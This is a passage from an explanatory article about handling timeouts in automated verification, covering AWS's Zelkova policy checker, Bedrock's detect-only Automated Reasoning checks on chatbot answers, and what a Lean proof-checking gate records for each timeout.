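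Failing closed in this way prevents leaks, but it can also lock out the rightful users. Some smart locks depend on data stored this way, so a timeout could keep people out of their own homes. This can happen even if the users have changed nothing, because updating a solver can cause new timeouts. When Amazon's engineers tested a new version of one solver on about 15,000 slow queries, with a limit of 30 seconds, it solved some that the old version couldn't but timed out on others that the old one had solved. They worked with the solver's developers to fix what they could. They then added the new version to the portfolio and kept the old one, because they considered it unacceptable for even one customer to lose access after an update.

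The 30-second limit is much longer than most queries take. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and the limit is almost 190 times as long. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* reports that a later version of the public-access check took less than 3 seconds for 99.999 percent of the policies tested. Zelkova reached a billion queries a day by 2022. At that volume, the remaining 0.001 percent would be 10,000 queries a day, so there needs to be a rule for handling timeouts even if they are very rare.

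AWS also offers checks on what chatbots tell customers. A language model translates an answer into logic, and a solver compares it with the company's rules, for example on parental leave. If the analysis would take too long, the result is "too complex", according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* ranks this result as more severe than "invalid" in its sample code, and advises developers to split the answer into smaller parts or tell the user that it could not be verified.

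But these checks never block anything themselves. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes them as working in "detect mode only", so the developer's application has to act as the gate. If an answer still fails after a few rewrites, AWS allows the application to show the best version with a warning. The gate then opens without an acceptance, and the argument from the four cases no longer applies.

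The check may also not run. If a developer forgets to mark the text for checking, the request succeeds without an error, and the only sign is a usage count of zero. A Lean gate could fail in the same way if a script treated "no rejection in the log" as success. The script should look for a recorded acceptance of the exact file submitted.

### A record for each timeout

Operators can only set a sensible cap or compare checkers if they keep track of what happened at each timeout. A useful record is short:

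| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Hashes (digital fingerprints) of the export file and the required statement | Confirms that a rerun checks the same proof |
| Checker, exact version and settings | Shows whether an update caused the timeout |
| Limit reached and its size | Separates heartbeats, steps, clock time and memory |
| Time and memory used, and the machine | Shows whether the machine was overloaded |
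| Last declaration started | Tells the author which part to rewrite |
| Exit code and full error message | Reveals step limits that a script has recorded as rejections |
| Result of each rerun, with its checker and limit | Provides the data for choosing the cap |
| What the gate did, and who approved any exception | Shows whether anything got through without an acceptance |

Sutherland's page on the Riemann proof contains most of this. It gives the exact Lean4Lean revision and fingerprints for the export file. It also links to a log of the five modules that reached the default step limit and a log of the reruns, with the settings used. Anyone can therefore see that the final "pass" includes five reruns, and can repeat them.

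AWS recommends logging the action taken as well as the result. In a gate, the record of the action matters most when someone has made an exception, because the checker's own log will contain only the timeout.

The operator should also keep the slowest proofs that passed and run them before updating a checker. They are the first to time out if the new version is slower, and running them takes far less effort than explaining to an author why the gate no longer accepts a proof it accepted last month.
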